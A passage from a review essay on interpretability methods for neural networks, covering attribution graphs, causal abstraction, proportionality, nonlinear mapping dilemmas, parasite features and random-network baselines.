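4. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the channels' contributions from a small number of "modes". A mode is a set of channels that tend to contribute together.

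They compared these modes with modes from an autoencoder trained on the activations. The two autoencoders explained 85% and 84% of the variance on average. In the middle layers, the contribution modes corresponded more closely to image classes than the activation modes did. This is partly expected because the contributions are to the logit of the class the network predicted.

Disabling channels is a better test. For the class "black widow", Melander and colleagues disabled 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the class. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across the 1,000 classes, they had to disable fewer channels to stop the network from recognising a class when they used contribution modes rather than activation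 modes.

The results for ViT-B, a vision transformer, are weaker overall but more informative about relevance. In its residual stream, the activation modes matched the image classes better than the contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the network, disabling the channels in an activation mode reduced accuracy less on the matching class than on a randomly chosen one. Disabling the channels in a contribution mode reduced accuracy more on the matching class, as intended. The channels most active for a class may therefore work against recognising it. These tests were small, with six trials per layer, each covering ten classes and ten images per class, but they are a clear case of a class being easier to decode from channels that contribute less to recognising it.

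Melander and colleagues built CODEC's modes from positive contributions only, so the modes can miss a channel that matters because it suppresses a class. In a transformer, the contributions within one MLP layer do not add up to the output, because the skip connection carries most of the signal past the layer. Disabling a whole MLP layer in ViT-B lowered accuracy by only about 10%. Melander and colleagues also measured how long the contributions take to compute in a language model, but they have not yet decomposed those contributions.

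### Features as nodes and effects as edges

Attribution graphs break a computation into named features and the steps between them. They rely on transcoders, which use sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder therefore approximates the layer's computation, while a sparse autoencoder approximates a single activation.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024.

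They first replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder. The new model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. (They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases do not inflate the figure.) To study a particular prompt more accurately, they built a "local" replacement model:

- They ran the original model on the prompt and held its attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had in that run.
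- At each layer and position, they added the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. This correction is an error node.

On that prompt, the local model's activations and output match the original's exactly. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that they match because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses. If the real MLP output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error node supplies 3. If the transcoder predicts 0, the error node supplies 10 and the match is still exact. Like the constant total in LRP, the match is guaranteed by how the method is built, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

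With attention and normalisation held constant, each feature's input is a sum, and each term becomes an edge in the graph. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. The edge between them then has a weight of 2. If other features add 1.5 and an error node adds −0.5, the total input is 3, and the "say Austin" feature activates if this is above its threshold. The graph also has nodes for the tokens in the prompt and for the output logits.

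Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute values of each node's incoming edges and divide them by their sum, so edges of 3 and −2 become 0.6 and 0.4. To calculate a node's influence on the output, they multiply these shares along each path from the node to the output and add up the results. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, which removes about nine tenths of the nodes. Because the calculation ignores signs, two nodes that cancel each other out can both rank highly, even if removing them together would change nothing.

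### Checking a graph against the original model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The researchers grouped similar features by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, "capital" features promote "say a capital" features, and both of these promote "say Austin" features. The "Dallas" features also promote "say Austin" by a path that bypasses "Texas".

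The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original:

- When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals.
- When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

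The replacement is the most convincing of these tests. Suppressing a feature might change the answer just because it damages the model, but damage would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers inserted.

However, some of the agreement between graphs and experiments is automatic. The researchers hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer. Any direct effect on a feature before that layer must match the graph, because the same weights determine both. Only effects after that layer can contradict the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's final output. Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention weights at their original values, so their experiments could not reveal effects that work by changing those weights.

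The changes also had to be large. Setting a feature to zero often didn't change the answer, so the researchers set features to negative multiples of their original strength. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that large changes are needed because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Such changes also put the network into states that it doesn't naturally produce.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph has one route that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 is 12, but the answer was 91. The experiment supports the claim that the routes are separate, but not a detailed account of what each one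 computes.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the 18-layer model more broadly. They removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence that the graph assigned to a pair of features and the measured effect. They also made the same small changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed considerably more over later layers.

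Error nodes are part of the reason. Suppose again that an MLP output is 10, the transcoder predicts 7, and the error node adds the missing 3. A researcher then changes an earlier feature, and the real output drops to 2 while the transcoder's prediction drops to 5. The local model matched the real output exactly before the change, but the error node still adds 3, so the local model now gives 8 instead of 2.

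### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and stress that the published examples are successes. The most common omission from the graphs may be attention. Because the method holds attention weights constant, a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to those positions.

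Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output but omits the main step, which is finding the word that followed "Aunt" before. The indirect object task would probably have the same problem. The S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend, so a graph that treats attention as constant would omit their main effect.

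The graphs also show only active features, although a feature can matter because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the prompt names someone the model has learned about. To explain an answer about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". This method again requires choosing a contrast, which a graph for a single prompt had seemed to make unnecessary.

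Error nodes leave another gap because they have no inputs and no interpretation. In a graph for a deliberately misspelled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes at the misspelled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Errors may also matter in circuits built from sparse autoencoders. In an experiment on verbs by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, removing the errors in the residual stream severely reduced performance, while removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs reduced it less.

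Cross-layer features can also hide steps. On a prompt that ends in "Copenhagen", graphs from ordinary transcoders, which cover one layer each, show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges the repeated features, so its graph omits this exchange. The resulting graph is shorter and easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if the model does pass the signal back and forth.

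*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests how accurately transcoders reconstruct each MLP's output and how closely the whole replacement model's predictions match the original's. Its transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately than one version built from the model's own neurons and less accurately than another. Yet the transcoder model's predictions were substantially further from the original's than those of any neuron version. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but they used a different model and a simple baseline that set weakly active neurons to zero. The transcoders' advantage may therefore depend on the method used to select neurons.

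Results in image models are also mixed. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that a vision transformer classified images almost as well after transcoders replaced its late layers. Performance dropped when they replaced every layer at every position, and cross-layer transcoders behaved much like ordinary ones. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders in six settings in an image generator and found that transcoders were as accurate or slightly better for the same number of active features. Transcoders therefore seem to lose little accuracy compared with autoencoders, but errors still build up when they replace a whole network.

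### Whether a graph names the messages

Salmon admitted that his network of causal processes was like a diagram of telephone lines without the messages. An attribution graph shows more than that, because its nodes are features rather than components and its edges measure how much each feature adds to the next. In the Dallas example, "Texas" looks like a message, and replacing it with "California" confirms that these features carry information about which state is meant.

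But the researchers name the features themselves, mostly after reading texts that activate each one. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check the names against every possible sum, and found that they had made many mistakes. For example, they had named a feature "a sum ending in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expect such mistakes to be more common for features whose meaning is less clear-cut than a digit.

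A feature's name can also be correct but cover more than one property. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, and all of them promote features for saying "D". Ameisen and colleagues observe that only the word's first letter matters here. But the features also respond to a particular word with a particular meaning, so suppressing them removes information about the word and its meaning along with its first letter.

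A single node in the graph combines the first letter of "Digital" with its meaning. To find out which property affects the acronym, a researcher could replace the "Digital" features with features for "Dental", which has the same first letter, and then with features for "Electronic", which has a related meaning. If only "Electronic" changes the acronym, the letter is the relevant property. The edges from the node to "say D" are a reason to run this experiment, but their sizes can't show which property matters.

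## Whether the evidence picks out one description of the relevant feature

Some properties can't be removed without removing others. Everything scarlet is red, so a card can't lose its redness and stay scarlet. A network's features can be nested in the same way, and then several descriptions of what matters to its output may pass the same intervention test.

### The pigeon and the scarlet triangle

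The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the standard example in 1992. Sophie is a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Yablo says she pecked because the triangle was red, rather than because it was scarlet, since a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, including everything the effect required and nothing more. "Scarlet" is too specific because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "coloured" is too general because she would have ignored a blue one.

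Woodward has a version based on what-if questions. Ideally, a cause variable gives accurate information about when each outcome would occur, and draws no distinctions that make no difference to the outcome. We could describe the triangle's colour in three ways:

- "Scarlet or not scarlet" gives too little information, because a triangle that isn't scarlet might be crimson or blue.
- The exact shade always predicts correctly whether Sophie pecks, but many changes of shade, such as scarlet to crimson, don't affect her.
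- "Red or not red" meets both conditions.

Woodward treats proportionality as a standard for better explanations, so scarlet can still count as a cause on his view.

Laura Franklin-Hall, another philosopher of science, objects that the result depends on which variables we start with. Suppose the variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at one and ignores the other, so this variable also gives accurate information without unnecessary distinctions, and it meets Woodward's conditions just as well as "red or not red" does. Marcellesi's comparison of hexed salt with diamond relies on the same gap. One could reply that the variable ought to cover every colour the triangle might have had, but proportionality doesn't help us decide which colours those are.

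### Three descriptions of a plural subject

Suppose the state of a small network is a pair of numbers (s, t), where s is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and t identifies the noun, with 3 for "key" and 5 for "dog". The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 4s − 2. For "The key", the state is (0, 3) and the network outputs "is". A researcher could test three claims about what would make it output "are".

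| What supposedly matters | Intervention on "The key" | New state | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector (1, 3) | Copy the whole state from "The keys" | (1, 3) | 2 |
| The direction of s | Raise s to 1 and leave t alone | (1, 3) | 2 |
| The property "plural" | Copy s from another plural sentence, "The dogs" | (1, 3) | 2 |

All three claims pass. They could hardly fail to agree here, since each intervention puts the network in the same state.

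Proportionality counts against the vector, which is too specific in the way that "scarlet" is, because the state (1, 5) would also have led to "are". The choice between the other two descriptions depends on the outcome being explained. If the outcome is the chosen word, the exact value of s is also too specific, because any value above ½ gives "are". If the outcome is the logit difference, the exact value matters, so "plural" is not specific enough.

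Of the three descriptions, only "plural" is also a claim about sentences. If every plural noun in the experiment ended in -s, then "ends in -s" would fit the results equally well. Testing only "key" and "keys" therefore has the same problem as showing Sophie only scarlet and cyan. To tell the two descriptions apart, the researcher would need to try "children", a plural that doesn't end in -s, and "bus", a singular that does.

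### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what it takes for a system to carry out, or implement, a particular algorithm. Their answer can also serve as a theory of relevance, on which a property matters to the output if it is a variable in an algorithm that the network implements. The test works like this:

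1. Write the network and the algorithm as causal models, each consisting of variables and a rule that computes each variable from others.
2. Choose a mapping that specifies which activations correspond to which variable of the algorithm, and which of their values correspond to which of its values.
3. Intervene on the network, let it run, and translate its final state into the algorithm's terms.
4. Translate the intervention itself into the algorithm's terms, and run the algorithm with that change.
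5. Check that steps 3 and 4 give the same result for every intervention that the mapping covers.

In symbols, with τ for the translation of states and ω for the translation of interventions,

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Their main example is a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning. Someone sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, then B₂, whether the second does, and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ have the same value.

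Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that uses two neurons to compare each pair of inputs. For inputs x₁ and x₂, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. Their outputs are equal only if the pair matches, so the mapping treats equal outputs as B₁ = "same". On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs, the second matches, and the answer is "no". If a researcher sets the first two neurons to zero, the network answers "yes", as the algorithm does when B₁ is set to "same". The mapping leaves out which of x₁ and x₂ was larger, because that doesn't affect the answer.

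Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no grouping of the neurons matched the algorithm, but after they rotated the activations, a grouping of the new coordinates did. Their full definition therefore allows a change of coordinates before the grouping. They leave open which changes to allow, and most of the later dispute is about that choice.

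Causal abstraction doesn't single out one level of detail. In the plural example, an algorithm that uses the exact value of s and one that uses only "plural" or "singular" can both match the network. Proportionality would favour the second for explaining the choice of word.

### What a variable represents

Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The first condition resembles decodability and the second resembles relevance, but neither concept covers the third.

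Suppose the small network reads "The key to the cabinets", sets s to 1 because of "cabinets", and answers "are". It seems natural to say s misrepresents the subject as plural, but we could also describe the network with a second algorithm, whose variable means "the subject is plural, or a plural noun comes between it and the verb". If this algorithm matches the network on every sentence, the network implements it by the strict definition, and s made no mistake.

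We can call the answer an error only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits less accurately. Geiger and colleagues suggest this preference can be justified, for instance if the simpler algorithm predicts more, or if a larger system treats the answer as something to correct.

They also hold that an activation gets its meaning largely from its causal role. In the hand-built network, the two neurons for a pair of faces represent "same expression" because together they correspond to a variable with that role in the algorithm. A permissive rule for mappings would therefore produce too many claims about representation as well as relevance.

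They illustrate the danger with a circuit that solves the matching task by another method. One variable, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing later uses it, so it has no effect on the output. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂.

We can relabel the circuit by setting B₁ equal to D₁ and setting B₂ to 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. Under these labels, the output is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal, which is the two-step algorithm. When the first pair matches and the second doesn't, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0.

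- Changing D₁ to 0 leaves D₂ at 0, so the output remains 0.
- Changing B₁ to 0 while B₂ stays at 0 requires D₁ to be 0 and D₂ to be different from it. D₂ therefore becomes 1, and so does the output.

The idle variable appears to control the answer because "changing B₁" now includes changing D₂. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that this circuit implements the two-step algorithm in a minimal sense, but they doubt that the algorithm explains how the circuit solves the task. Even the minimal claim is hard to accept if relevance depends on what the circuit uses.

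### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how many explanations fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

The network had 85 circuits, meaning parts that compute XOR correctly with everything else removed. A reading of a circuit treats each of its neurons as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with that neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

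Next they worked in the other direction. They started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each algorithm.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection may count as separate. Redundancy also means that two circuits can both be real. But the two algorithms compute different intermediate steps, and interchange interventions could not distinguish between them.

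As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

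It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They could not search the earlier layers.

### Any network and any algorithm

With flexible enough mappings, the problem no longer depends on having a small network or a simple task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

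- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions roughly explain why this works. If every input has its own activation, a complicated enough mapping can act as a lookup table that identifies the input. If every output has an activation that produces it, the mapping can send every swap to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

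The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task. The algorithm they tried to match to the models had one intermediate variable, for the order of the names. They searched for a match using a small reversible network as a nonlinear mapping. They then tested the match on prompts held out from the search, and it was perfect in models with random weights.

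In the largest model, an eight-layer mapping matched nearly perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once training had finished.

They found the same pattern in a three-layer network trained on the matching task. With linear mappings, the match was much worse in the third layer, which might suggest that the intermediate results are in the earlier layers. With nonlinear mappings, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex mapping also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. However, one algorithm, which copies the first input, stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, so the mapping that the theorem guarantees may exist without being easy to learn.

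### Features that depend on another feature's pathway

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that mappings can match the wrong algorithm even when only linear ones are allowed. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records the subject's gender as −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so gender can't affect the verb.

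A swap can make a feature seem to matter to the output when it doesn't. Suppose a model's state is (g, n), where g is the gender neuron and n is −½ for a singular subject and ½ for a plural one. The model answers "are" if n is positive and "is" if n is negative. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −½) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −½), so the answer to both is "is". If we replace the first state's component along (1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between g and n, with the second state's component, we add (1, 1) to the first state. The result is (0, ½), which changes the answer to "are".

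The gender neuron's activation differs between the sentences, and the number direction turns that difference into a different verb. Sutter and colleagues call the combination a parasite feature. In Makelov and colleagues' illusion, the swap worked by activating a direction that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Here the model uses the number direction all the time, so checking for inactive directions would not reveal the problem.

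This small example is easy to check. If gender determined the verb, the model would follow "The woman next to the counter" with "are" even without an intervention, and it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues nevertheless report that alignment search found parasite features in trained models, both for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

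They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate description. Their definition requires the two directions to be "causally independent" in normal operation, which they acknowledge is difficult to define. A researcher therefore needs to know something about which properties the network uses before they can recognise a parasite feature.

### Simpler mappings, new inputs and random networks

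Despite these results, there are good reasons to prefer linear mappings. Components read from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, so a linear feature is easy for later layers to use. A complicated mapping may perform a computation that no part of the network could perform. Allowing only linear mappings also excludes the relabelled circuit with the idle D₁, because no linear mapping turns D₁ and D₂ into B₁ and B₂.

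Some features may not be linear. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by using a vector's direction to encode each symbol and its size to encode the symbol's position. They know of no case in which a pretrained language model encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, but that may be partly because most researchers look for linear encodings. A rule that features must be linear may therefore miss real ones, but without any rule almost any description matches the network, which is the dilemma that Sutter and colleagues' title refers to.

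*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) addresses a narrower part of the problem by assuming a successful match and examining which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve it.

Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge explanations by how well they generalise. Suppose a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child is using the two-step algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with arrows. Likewise, if a network compares a price with two limits, the same mapping should also predict its answers when the prices are in another currency. A mapping that works by looking up the original inputs would fail this test because it has no entries for the new ones.

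The new inputs have to differ from those used in the search in ways that would make a wrong mapping perform badly, as "children" and "bus" do for the claim about plurals. This is a stronger requirement than testing on held-out examples. Sutter and colleagues' mappings for random models were perfect on held-out prompts, but those prompts had the same structure as the ones used in the search.

Another safeguard is to run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard software found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

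The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, with random weights. A probe trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could predict better than chance whether a review was positive, and several of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated significantly with whether it was. Méloux and colleagues propose checking every finding by applying the same method to the same architecture with random weights and comparing the results. For probes, this check removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

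In the Pythia results, the eight-layer mapping fails the comparison because it does as well before training as afterwards, so its success in the trained model is no evidence that training built anything. The linear mapping passes, but Méloux and colleagues call this a very low bar, and a parasite feature would probably pass too. A random network is unlikely to have a direction that reliably changes "is" to "are", so the false claim about gender would fit the trained model much better than the random one.

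### What researchers assume and what they claim

An experiment supports a causal claim only if certain conditions hold, which statisticians call identification assumptions. For activation patching, these include that the patch doesn't activate a normally unused route and that the output measure captures the behaviour being studied. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state such assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed.

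They first audited ten well-known papers. None had a dedicated section on assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers supported a causal claim with a measure of success, such as how much a patch changed the output, without separating that measure from the assumptions behind the claim. Three others did the same but with some caveats. The remaining two, both studies of how such methods fail, clearly separated the measure from the assumptions.

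In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. The audit again found no sections dedicated to assumptions, and it found the same substitution in 19 or 26 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. This is weak evidence, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and a section on assumptions would normally be in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The examples therefore support the case for disclosure better than the counts do.

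Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them, sorting the claims by whether each was about a correlation, the effect of an intervention, or what would have happened in a particular case. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, a paper might show that disabling a circuit changes the output and then call it "the" circuit for that behaviour. The count depends heavily on how one reads verbs like "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gaps to unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable results.

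Their remedy is to ask which hypotheses the available experiments can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, sentiment and topic can't be distinguished using data in which they always change together. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Sorting texts into two classes may not require separating sentiment from topic, but editing a single fact requires much finer distinctions.

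### A fact about the network or a choice of description

People who accept all of these results can still disagree about what they imply. On one view, a network uses some features and not others, but we sometimes can't tell from the evidence which ones it uses. The extra gender neuron supports this view, because adding a neuron with no outgoing connections can't make a model use gender, whatever mapping someone finds.

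On the other view, a feature is relevant only relative to a chosen level of description. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a version of this view in which researchers choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Before they choose, there is no single correct explanation, but afterwards how well each explanation does is a matter of fact.

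Both views seem right about some of the cases. "Plural" and "ends in -s" predict different verbs after "The children", so the choice between them is a factual question that testing one more sentence could settle. The vector (1, 3) and the property "plural" don't conflict on any sentence. The vector is one state that leads to "are", and the property groups it with others that do the same. The better description depends on whether someone wants to predict the word or the exact logits.

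The two algorithms for XOR are harder to classify. They describe different intermediate steps, so they seem to be rival claims about what the network does, but each passes every intervention test under its own mapping. Geiger and colleagues could accept that the network implements both and ask which better predicts its behaviour on new inputs or after further training. Someone who holds the first view will regard the answer as indirect evidence about which steps the network really takes. On the second view, there may be nothing more to find out. XOR also leaves little room for new tests, because two binary inputs have only four combinations. Researchers can give a language model any number of sentences, so they can keep looking for ones where the rival descriptions predict different behaviour.
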